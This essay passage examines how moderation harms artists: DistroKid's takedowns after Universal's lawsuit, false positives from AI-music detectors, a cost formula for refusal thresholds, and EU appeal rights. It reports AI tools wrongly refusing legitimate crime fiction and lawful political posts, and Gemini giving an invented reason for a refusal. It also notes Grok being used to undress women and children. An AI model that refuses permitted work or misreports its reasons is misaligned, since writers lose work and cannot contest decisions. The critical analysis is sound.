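Independent musicians can't usually upload songs directly to Spotify and similar services. They pay a distributor, which delivers the songs and collects the royalties. The largest, DistroKid, handles 30% to 40% of all new music and about 35,000 tracks a day, according to *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026).

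On September 15, 2026, Universal Music Group, the biggest record company, sued DistroKid in Delaware. Universal accuses DistroKid of distributing sped-up and slowed-down copies of its recordings without permission, and of presenting itself as an opponent of AI "slop" while flooding streaming services with it (Boles, 2026, *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*). DistroKid denies the accusations and asked the court on December 4 to dismiss the case, calling the claim that it lacks adequate filters "flat-out wrong".

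In the weeks after the suit, musicians began reporting that their songs had disappeared. A musician called McGwire lost six. He said that the reason given for one was an uncleared sample, but that the song he had supposedly sampled came out two years after his. Others said they had lost acoustic recordings with no samples, covers they were paying to license through DistroKid, and recordings old enough to be out of copyright. Many notices named only Universal as the complainant and gave no way to dispute the claim. ROMBO Magazine's *DistroKid Removes Independent Artists' Albums Amid UMG Copyright Suit* (2026) reports that Josh Sahunta, an artist in Nashville, had his royalties frozen without learning what he had allegedly copied.

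DistroKid confirmed that it had removed "a very small number of recordings" because of Universal's claims, and said it regretted the disruption. Its catalogue holds more than 20 million tracks, so even one in a thousand would be more than 20,000.

Some musicians blamed AI detection. Gouveia (2026), in *The AI Purge Has Begun*, wrote that the industry's software couldn't tell who was human and that real artists were losing their songs as a result. That may have happened in some cases, but DistroKid's explanation and McGwire's notice both point to copyright claims. Houghton inferred that DistroKid had tightened its automated enforcement because of the lawsuit, but the company has not confirmed this. If McGwire's dates are right, his removal was a mistake whatever caused it, because his song came before the one he allegedly sampled.

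DistroKid had a strong financial reason to remove songs on thin evidence. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes. If a musician pays $25 a year, even a 1 in 6,000 chance of such an award gives her song an expected cost equal to her whole fee. The company loses $25 if she leaves, but she may lose listeners she spent years gaining.

Complaints about the lack of information are older than Universal's suit. Music Business Worldwide's *DistroKid faces potential class-action lawsuit over how it handles takedown requests* reports that a small label accused DistroKid of withholding the information the label needed to defend itself against an infringement claim.

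### Human songs that detectors mark as AI

AI detectors create a separate risk. Citing Digital Music News, Boisvert (2026) reports in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* that tools from SubmitHub, Let's Submit, TrackVerifier and ACRCloud have marked human songs as AI-made. Electronic music is affected most, including tracks from the 1980s, which no AI generator could have made. Drum machines, synthesizers and altered voices all make a song more likely to be flagged. The tools use such features to estimate the probability that AI made a song, without examining how it was made.

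Flagging a song as AI-generated harms the musician only if someone acts on the flag. Bandcamp, an online store popular with independent musicians, banned AI-generated music in 2026, and smaller labels and distributors use detectors to screen submissions. King (2026) warns in *Human Enough?* that platforms can treat detectors' estimates as conclusive. Boisvert describes songs being wrongly flagged and the risk of removal, but names no musician who lost a song this way, so it is unclear how often this has happened.

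Even a small error rate would affect many people. If a detector wrongly marks 1% of human songs and 100,000 human songs arrive in a day, it marks

0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 songs a day.

A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human-made songs as AI would make at most 350 such errors a day on DistroKid's 35,000 daily tracks, or about 128,000 a year. The daily volume comes from Houghton, but the 1% error rate is hypothetical, and real detectors may do better or worse.

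As with age prediction, a detector with a high success rate could still make many mistakes. If 30% of DistroKid's 35,000 daily tracks are AI-made, and the detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of human songs, nearly 98% of the songs it flags would be AI-made, but it would still flag 245 human songs a day.

The errors would also be spread unevenly. If a tenth of human songs are electronic and the detector wrongly marks 5.5% of those as AI but only 0.5% of the rest, the overall error rate is still 1%. If the errors are independent, a folk singer with a ten-track album would have about a 5% chance of at least one wrong mark, and an electronic producer about 43%. The errors probably aren't independent, because tracks on one album tend to sound alike, so the producer is more likely to lose either no songs or several at once.

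The rule itself can shut out people who do make songs with AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025) reports that the song generator Udio settled a copyright suit with Universal in October 2025 and stopped letting subscribers download their songs from its app. Subscribers can't upload those songs to streaming services, no matter how much of the writing was their own. Universal says that its case against DistroKid is not about clearly labelled AI music.

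### What fake streams take from musicians

Distributors and streaming services have good reason to look for fraud. Streaming services divide a shared pool of money according to how often each song is played. Fraudsters upload songs, now often AI-made, and use automated accounts to play them, so part of the pool goes to music nobody listened to.

If 2,500 musicians share $1 million and each has 100,000 streams, each receives $400. If fraudsters then add 10 million fake streams to the 250 million real ones, they collect about $38,500, and each musician's payment falls to about $385. A company that owned 35% of the real streams, roughly Universal's share of the recorded-music market, would lose about $13,500.

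DistroKid argues that Universal, with that market share, would gain more from inflated streams than a distributor would. With a fixed royalty pool, this is true only if the fake accounts play Universal's songs. DistroKid's stronger argument is that it charges a flat fee, so it doesn't earn more when a customer uploads more.

Now suppose a detector stops all the fraud but also wrongly removes 1% of the musicians. The 2,475 who remain receive about $404 each, $19 more than they did during the fraud, while the other 25 receive nothing. The musicians as a group are better off, and most of those who don't make electronic music would probably vote for the detector.

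Looking for AI-made songs is also an indirect way to find fraud. An AI song may have real listeners, and a fraudster can just as easily use automated accounts to play a song a person recorded. Boles cites a report that found DistroKid had distributed 75.8% of 1,551 AI-made tracks, about twice its share of new music. The tracks were submitted to the charts of a group called the Streaming Integrity Initiative, so they weren't a random sample of uploads, and the figures don't show how many had fake streams.

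Universal and Sony's case against the song generator Suno may produce better numbers. Houghton (2026), in *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*, reports that the two labels have asked a court to make DistroKid disclose how many AI songs it carries, as evidence in that case. Boles mentions a dispute over DistroKid's AI-detection records in the same litigation. If those records include songs that DistroKid marked as AI and later cleared, they could replace the hypothetical 1% with a real error rate.

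## What a fairer calibration would require

A distributor that knew its detector's real error rate would still have to decide how many mistakes to accept. That depends on how much a wrongly removed song harms the musician and how much an undetected fraud harms everyone else. Social networks and makers of AI tools also have to balance refusals against missed harms when they set rules and thresholds, and when they decide what to offer the people they refuse.

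### When a refusal is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that granting a request leads to harm, H the cost of that harm, and R the cost of refusing a legitimate request. Granting the request costs pH on average. Refusing it costs (1 − p)R, because the refusal takes something from the user only if the request was legitimate. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

pH > (1 − p)R, which is the same as p > R/(R + H).

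If a harm is 19 times as bad as refusing a legitimate request, then R is 1, H is 19 and the threshold for refusal is 1/20, or 5%. Now suppose refusals hurt artists three times as much as the company assumed. With R at 3, the threshold rises to 3/22, or about 14%. The company should refuse a request with a 10% chance of harm under the first estimate but answer it under the second. A company that undercounts artists' losses will refuse too often, however good its classifier is. Companies are likely to undercount them, because abandoned ideas and softened scenes don't show up in their logs as refusals.

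Companies can undercount harm as well. If R is 3 and H is 19, but the company counts only half the harm, it will set its threshold at 24% instead of 14%. The women in Grok's altered pictures hadn't asked for them, so xAI could satisfy the tool's users while the women were harmed.

The company's losses are a poor measure of the harm from either a mistaken refusal or a harmful answer. If a novelist cancels a $20 subscription after a refusal, the company loses $20 a month, whether she lost an afternoon's work or a whole book. A lawsuit over one harmful answer could cost the company millions.

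The p in the formula is also different from a classifier's score, since a stabbing scene in a crime novel can score very high for violence but have almost no chance of leading to real violence. To use the formula, a company has to check how often requests at each score lead to harm.

A fairer calibration also has to account for how much harm a refusal prevents. If half the people who want to do harm would get the same thing elsewhere, a refusal prevents only half of H, and the threshold in the first example rises from 5% to 9.5%. R is likewise lower for artists who can easily switch tools than for those who can't.

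Downranking also harms artists, even though their posts stay up. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that hiding a post from people's feeds needs justification just as removing it does, because people post to be heard. Brown adds that nobody is owed a large audience. A painter with few viewers may have a complaint if the platform has stopped showing people her work, but not if they merely scroll past it.

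### One threshold or equal error rates

The formula gives one answer for a single request, but a threshold applies to thousands of people at once, and its mistakes may fall mostly on some of them. Suppose a writing tool receives 1,000 requests for crime fiction and 1,000 for children's fiction, each from a different writer. Ten in each group would lead to harm. The tool refuses everything above the same classifier score:

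| Genre | Legitimate requests | Wrongly refused | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime fiction | 990 | 150 | 15.2% |
| Children's fiction | 990 | 10 | 1.0% |

If the company loosens the threshold for crime fiction, it spares 100 writers a refusal but misses two more harms. That is worthwhile only if a missed harm is less than 50 times as bad as a refusal. If it is 19 times as bad, the company should loosen the threshold, but if it is 200 times as bad, the company should leave the threshold alone and tell crime writers why.

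Even after the change, the tool would wrongly refuse 50 crime writers, or 5.1%, which is five times the rate for children's authors. Advocates of equal error rates would object that a crime writer who has done nothing wrong loses work because her sentences resemble those of people who mean harm. Everyone benefits from safety, they would argue, so everyone should share the burden. Outsiders can also check error rates, but they have to trust a company's private estimate of H.

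Equal rates are a poor goal on their own, though. The company could reach them by refusing 40 more children's authors, which would help no crime writer. It could also keep loosening the crime threshold until it refused only ten writers, but the remaining requests have the highest scores, so sparing each additional writer would probably add more risk than sparing the one before.

The case for a single threshold is that two requests with the same risk should get the same answer, whoever sends them. The company doesn't have to sort users into groups, and nobody gains by claiming to belong to the wrong one. This matters most when the groups are based on identity, because a service with a separate threshold for gay comedians would need to know who is gay, and many users would rather put up with a few refusals than tell it.

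The same moderation score can correspond to different risks in different genres. A score of 0.6 for violence might mean a 2% chance of harm in a crime story, where violence is normal, and an 8% chance in a supposed children's story, where it is unusual. A company that refuses both at 0.6 is stricter with crime writers than their risk justifies. It would be fairer to set a separate threshold for each genre so that refusals begin at the same level of risk.

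Repeated refusals may justify going further. The sixth refusal in a week can harm a writer more than the first, because by then she may be about to stop asking. If so, R is higher for people the tool often refuses, and the formula itself gives them a higher threshold. The company can use any remaining gap to see where to improve its classifier.

### Limits that apply whatever the cost

Some material shouldn't be judged by comparing H with R. With sexual images of children, H is so large that the formula would put the threshold close to zero. If H were a million times R, a company should refuse any request with more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing such an image, and no classifier can measure risks that small. The child also gains nothing when a company allows more requests, so sparing any number of artists an inconvenience can't make up for the harm.

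Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, argue that platforms should remove far less of the content that distresses people, but they assume that clearly illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images, must still be removed.

A strict rule still leaves doubtful cases. AI Dungeon's filter was enforcing this limit when it blocked the sentence about an 8-year-old laptop. A company can ban a category of content outright and still check whether a given sentence belongs to it. It can hold back the output while a second model or a person reviews the sentence, and it shouldn't punish the user until someone has reviewed it.

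The list of absolute limits should also be short, because a company may be tempted to add whatever embarrasses it. A gory painting of an invented person doesn't belong on it, but sexual fakes of real people come close, since the victims never agreed to take part and can't undo the damage.

### When "it's for a novel" should count

Outside those limits, the obvious remedy is for tools to take context into account, which users of all six tools in the study by Gao and colleagues found lacking. An age rating would give a tool a definite standard to follow. A scriptwriter working to TV-14 could get the level of violence normal for that rating, and a children's author could ask for less.

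Ratings help with what a scene depicts, but they can't make working instructions for a poison safe.

Anyone can also claim to be writing a novel. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests come from people who mean harm, and two of those ten mention a novel, as do 495 of the other 990. The risk among requests that mention a novel is then 2 in 497, or 0.4%, compared with 1% overall, so the claim is useful evidence that a request is harmless. But if tools start granting requests because of the claim, all ten senders who mean harm will learn to make it. The risk would then rise to 10 in 505, or 2%, making the mention of a novel a mild warning sign.

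A company could ask for proof that is harder to fake, such as a publishing contract or a portfolio. That would work well for established artists but badly for beginners, fan fiction writers and anyone who uses a pen name to hide their writing from an employer. A long manuscript is no longer good proof, because AI can write one.

Judging a request by the harm the text could do outside the story is safer than judging it by who is asking. A stabbing scene teaches nobody to stab, so the tool can write it without checking who is asking. Precise quantities of a poison are dangerous even if the person asking is an acclaimed novelist.

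### Settings, warnings and partial help

Gao and colleagues suggest letting users adjust the filters for different tasks. A horror illustrator could allow blood in her paintings and keep the stricter setting for work with a school. The researchers acknowledge that malicious users and minors could abuse this, so they propose adding parental controls and offering the settings only to people with no record of misuse.

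That last condition could exclude the people who need the settings. If the company counts flags, a crime writer who has been wrongly refused six times a week for a year will have a bad record. The company should count only violations that someone has confirmed. Settings for adults also depend on age checks, which misjudge some adults and some children.

On social platforms, viewers could control the settings instead. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh interviewed 12 people about ordinary posts that distressed them. One participant had such a severe phobia of centipedes that seeing a picture of one made them throw and break their phone. The researchers then built a browser extension that changes only the part of a post a user wants to avoid and marks every altered post with a symbol. Someone recovering from an eating disorder can still see friends at dinner, with the food blurred or turned into an impressionist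 painting.

In two user studies, people felt safer and more in control with the extension. The same approach could let a photographer keep her nudes online while viewers who dislike nudity see a blur. She might not enjoy having her photograph altered, but unlike with a removal, other viewers would still see the original. However, the extension protects only the viewer. A woman whose former partner has posted her picture needs it taken down for everyone.

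Gao and colleagues recommend that AI tools give a warning, or a masked or modified result, when a refusal is likely to be a mistake. They cite earlier research in which flat, unexplained refusals frustrated users most, and users were more satisfied when the system did a related task instead.

Partial help is less generous than it sounds. Suppose it costs a legitimate user 0.3 instead of the full 1 for a refusal, and prevents 80% of the harm. With H at 19, the cheapest response is:

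| Chance of harm | With two choices | With partial help available |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Full answer | Full answer |
| 2% to 5% | Full answer | Partial help |
| 5% to 16% | Refusal | Partial help |
| Above 16% | Refusal | Refusal |

Writers in the third row gain and writers in the second row lose, and there could easily be more who lose. If 100 requests fall between 2% and 5% and 20 fall between 5% and 16%, partial help takes about 29 from writers in the lower range and gives about 13 back to those in the higher range. It still reduces the total loss because it prevents harm, but a company would be wrong to advertise it as a benefit to artists.

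Whatever the tool leaves out, it should say so. A novelist who reads "this version omits the stabbing" can write the stabbing herself.

### Refusals that some writers would choose

R is not always positive. *Beyond Compliance* tested refusals of harmless requests on 22 creative writers in mid-2025. Each brought three requests from their own work, for help with planning, drafting and revising. They first saw GPT-4o's normal answers. The researchers then instructed the model to refuse, and each writer read at least 18 refusals in tones ranging from romantic to insulting. The refusals explained why a person might do the task better and suggested other activities, such as visiting a café for ideas.

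Some writers found this useful. One had planned to revise whatever the AI produced, but decided after a refusal to look for real experiences to make the writing more realistic. Another, who wanted feedback on a story about a real religion, realised that the AI might mislead them into offending readers.

The timing of a refusal mattered a great deal. One writer said they might give up more easily if it came at the start, when their ideas were unclear. Another said that being refused when they already knew what they wanted would only spoil their enjoyment. Most writers wanted both an explanation and an alternative. They disagreed about tone: some liked a friendly refusal, others wanted a plain one, and a few enjoyed the challenge of an insult.

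These writers lost very little because they had already seen the normal answers and expected the refusals. They might have minded more if they had faced a deadline the next morning. The study also relied on what they said in interviews and did not measure whether their writing improved.

It supports an optional refusal setting that a writer can turn on for a first draft and off for proofreading, but it doesn't justify a company refusing people who haven't asked to be refused.

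### Reasons an artist can use

Gao and colleagues want companies to tell users at which stage moderation stopped a request and which rule the request may have broken. These details would help a refused artist decide what to do next. The artist can change a word if a filter blocked the prompt, but if it blocked the finished picture, the prompt may be fine and another attempt may work.

The explanation for a refusal has to come from the part of the system that made the decision. Some users who asked chatbots why their requests were refused got invented answers. One user asked Gemini for a script for a relaxation video with hypnosis and finger snaps, and it replied that this could be dangerous and needed a professional.

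Gao and colleagues also want companies to publish their lists of blocked words. This would have saved people a lot of guessing about "headshot" and "placenta", but it would also tell someone making sexual fakes exactly which words to avoid. A company could instead name the rule behind every refusal, which reveals much less, and share the full word list only with outside auditors.

The reasons platforms give can be too vague to be useful. The German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte has complained that YouTube often fails to explain its decisions in detail, or does so only after long delays, which leaves users unable to argue against them. This is the group's allegation, not a regulator's finding. Musicians who received DistroKid notices naming only Universal had much the same problem.

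### Appeals with deadlines

An appeal helps most while the work still has an audience. YouTube's 30-day wait between appeals was far too long for Abra Cadabra's single. A reasonable deadline would depend on how much the delay would harm the artist. A day might be enough for an ordinary post, and a few hours for one that advertises tonight's concert. For a refused prompt, even an hour is too long, so a second, more capable model should check it immediately.

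A fast appeal also lowers the threshold for refusal. If the harm to an artist is 3 when she can't correct a refusal and 1 when she can, the right threshold falls from 14% to 5%. A company with a good appeals process can therefore defend a stricter filter than one that takes five months to restore a closed account.

Reviewers can meet any appeal deadline by rejecting everything. Companies could automatically restore work when the deadline passes, but people spreading abuse could then send thousands of appeals and wait for time to run out. Automatic restoration should therefore exclude work that crosses the absolute limits and accounts with confirmed abuse. Companies should also publish how many appeals succeed, how long appeals take and how many decisions they reverse only after a journalist asks about them.

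An appeal can't help an artist whose work does break the rule, such as a photographer of nudes on Instagram. People who have given up don't appeal, so a low number of appeals doesn't prove that users are content.

### Whether European law gives users of AI tools an appeal

Some of these remedies are already law in the European Union. The Digital Services Act imposes different duties on different types of service, with extra ones for the largest (European Commission, 2025). An artist's rights therefore depend on how the law classifies the company that refused her.

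Article 17 requires hosting services, which store users' material, to give clear and specific reasons when they restrict that material as illegal or against their terms. Article 20 covers online platforms, which also spread users' material to the public. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces its rule that platforms must let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision.

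A musician has the right to complain not only about removals but also if a platform stops her earning money from her songs, according to the text of Article 20 published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Platforms must handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner", but the article sets no specific deadline. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform.

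ChatGPT is harder to classify. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors and fundamental rights.

ChatGPT's designation under the DSA gives a novelist no way to appeal a refused scene, because Article 20 applies to online platforms and ChatGPT is designated as a search engine. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that the designation concerns the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They list the duties as risk assessments, safeguards, audits, access to data and public reports. Whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function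 separately remains open.

In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is partly a platform too. They say it counts as hosting because it stores users' prompts, and they see the features of a platform in custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users set up for particular tasks. They acknowledge that scholars still disagree about where even ordinary search engines belong in the Act.

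The law professor Joan Barata takes nearly the opposite view. In an interview reported in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025), he said ChatGPT didn't seem to fit any of the Act's three main categories, including hosting. He also said some of a chatbot's content policies exist only as technical settings, not as written rules. If so, a company might be unable to tell a novelist which rule she had broken, even if it wanted to.

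Lorente and Gardhouse's argument would help some artists more than others:

| Decision | Right to reasons | Right to complain |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram removes a painting | Yes | Yes |
| YouTube stops a musician earning from a video | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI removes a custom GPT that a writer built and published | Yes, if ChatGPT is a hosting service | Yes, if it is also a platform |
| ChatGPT refuses to write a murder scene | Doubtful | Doubtful |

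The last row is doubtful even if ChatGPT is a platform. Article 17 concerns restrictions on material that the user has provided, and the murder scene doesn't exist yet. The novelist could argue that her prompt is the restricted material, but the company would reply that it received the prompt and declined the request. Until a court or the Commission settles this, her appeal depends on what OpenAI chooses to offer.

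### Publishing error rates by genre and group

The Act may help artists more through its rules on data access than through appeals. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers can request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and whether its safeguards work. Since those risks include harm to fundamental rights, a researcher could reasonably ask how often ChatGPT refuses crime fiction compared with romance. OpenAI might object that most fiction has nothing to do with search, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that the company must also assess.

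Companies don't have to wait for such a request. OpenAI used to publish a measure of mistaken refusals for its image generator, so it can evidently produce one. A useful version would give four figures for each genre: legitimate requests refused, legitimate requests answered with a tamer scene, harmful requests granted, and prompts tested. The second figure is needed because a company could reduce refusals by softening scenes instead, and the third because it could reduce both refusals and softening by switching the filter off.

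The number of prompts matters because small tests give imprecise results. If a tool refuses 15 of 100 legitimate crime prompts, its true refusal rate on similar prompts could plausibly be from 8% to 22%. If it refuses the same share of 1,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 13% to 17%, which is enough to tell whether crime writers are refused more often than authors with a 10% refusal rate.

The choice of prompts matters even more. A company that picks its own test can fill it with easy prompts, such as requests for birthday poems. An outside body should write the prompts with working artists, keep some of them secret so that companies can't train on them, and repeat the test whenever a model or filter changes. The test should include prompts that artists have stopped sending.

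Figures for groups of people are harder to obtain. A test can compare refusals of stories about Muslims and stories about Christians without asking who wrote them, but it can't show whether Muslim writers are refused more often, because that depends on what they ask for. Volunteers could share their logs with researchers, as the queer artists did in the 2024 workshops, which would be less intrusive than having companies record every user's religion.

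### What companies say about lawful but uncomfortable writing

Low error rates won't help if the rule is too vague for anyone to tell what counts as an error. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, examined eight AI companies' rules as they stood in May and June 2025, using three tests adapted from international human rights law. A rule should be clear enough for users to understand, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and restrict no more speech than necessary.

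Most of the rules did badly. OpenAI banned "disinformation" without defining it. Anthropic and Google gave some definition, and Anthropic's was the most detailed, but no company fully explained which harms justified its ban. xAI had no rule on disinformation and only told users not to mislead people.

The researchers also sent each model 64 lawful but controversial political prompts in August and September 2025. In some they asked for arguments in favour of a view, and in others for a Facebook post promoting it.

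| Company and model | Score for written rules, out of 16 | Arguments supplied | Facebook posts written |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 4 | 100% | 68% |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 100% | 58% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 100% | 85% |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 11 | 100% | 100% |

None of the prompts asked for fiction, but the gap between the last two columns should interest novelists. A demagogue in a novel makes speeches, which are closer to the Facebook post than to a list of arguments for his views. A model that explains bigotry clearly might therefore still refuse to write a convincing speech for a bigoted character.

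The figures are imprecise because the team sent each prompt only once. A model that answered 80% of the 64 prompts could plausibly have a true rate between 70% and 90%. The team also counted answers with added counterarguments as acceptances, although counterarguments make a villain less convincing. All of these models have since been replaced or updated.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that three companies' models answered a larger share of requests than in their smaller test in February 2024. Anthropic's rate had risen from 36% to 73%, Google's from 46% to 91% and OpenAI's from 71% to 80%. They took this as a sign that companies can allow more lawful speech "without compromising safety". Their test can't show that, because it contained no harmful requests.

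The report ranked Grok 4 first in October 2025, with 65% of the possible points. Two months later, people were using Grok to undress women and children on X. The ranking covered text, not pictures, so it wasn't wrong about what it measured. But it gave points for openness and took none away for missed harm, which means it counted R in the formula but left out H.

The companies' policies on fiction and sexual material differ in ways the ranking didn't cover. OpenAI's published examples, such as the story on the train, give writers a fair idea of what the model will refuse. xAI's Grok has written graphic sex scenes, but the company says it blocks users from editing real people into revealing clothes. That line is sensible, if xAI enforces it, because it protects real people while leaving novelists free to write about invented characters.

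Anthropic has been unusually open about accepting false alarms from Fable 5's biology filter, so a thriller writer who disagrees with that choice can still see how the company made it. According to the 2025 report, Google discloses more than the other companies about governments' requests to remove material or suspend accounts. Rappers have particular reason to want these figures because Google owns YouTube.

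Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues want companies to adopt human rights law as a minimum standard, though they acknowledge it doesn't legally bind them. In the United States, a law imposing fairer rules on platforms could conflict with the First Amendment. Brown notes that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated platforms' choices about which posts to display as protected expression. A state law requiring Instagram to show more nudes, or to refuse photographers and painters at equal rates, would probably face the same objection. American artists must therefore rely mainly on persuasion, unless a company gives them the rights that Europeans have.

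### Artists who help write the rules

Persuasion works better if artists are present when the company writes the rule. Expertise helped in the drill case, where the Oversight Board's experts understood slang that Meta had misread. Painters could similarly have told Instagram in 2019 that its exception for nude paintings did not address paintings of sex.

A meeting alone achieves little. Instagram's discussion with artists that year was confidential, so outsiders could not check what the artists had asked for. Public consultations are easier to check. Don't Delete Art and the National Coalition Against Censorship, for example, could publish what they told the Oversight Board.

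Companies would also have to decide which artists to ask. Artists with time for meetings tend to be established, and they may want protection from imitators more than freedom for fan fiction. Most of the visual artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues never use generative AI, and many would probably ask for more refusals. The study of reclaimed slurs found that even people who share an identity disagree.

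The company should also consult people who aren't artists. A photographer can explain how a nudity rule affects her work, but a woman whose former partner has posted nude pictures of her knows more about what happens when the rule is too weak. The company should pay everyone it consults for their time and publish what each person asked for, what it decided and why. If it then chooses a threshold of 5%, they can at least argue about whether R is really 1.
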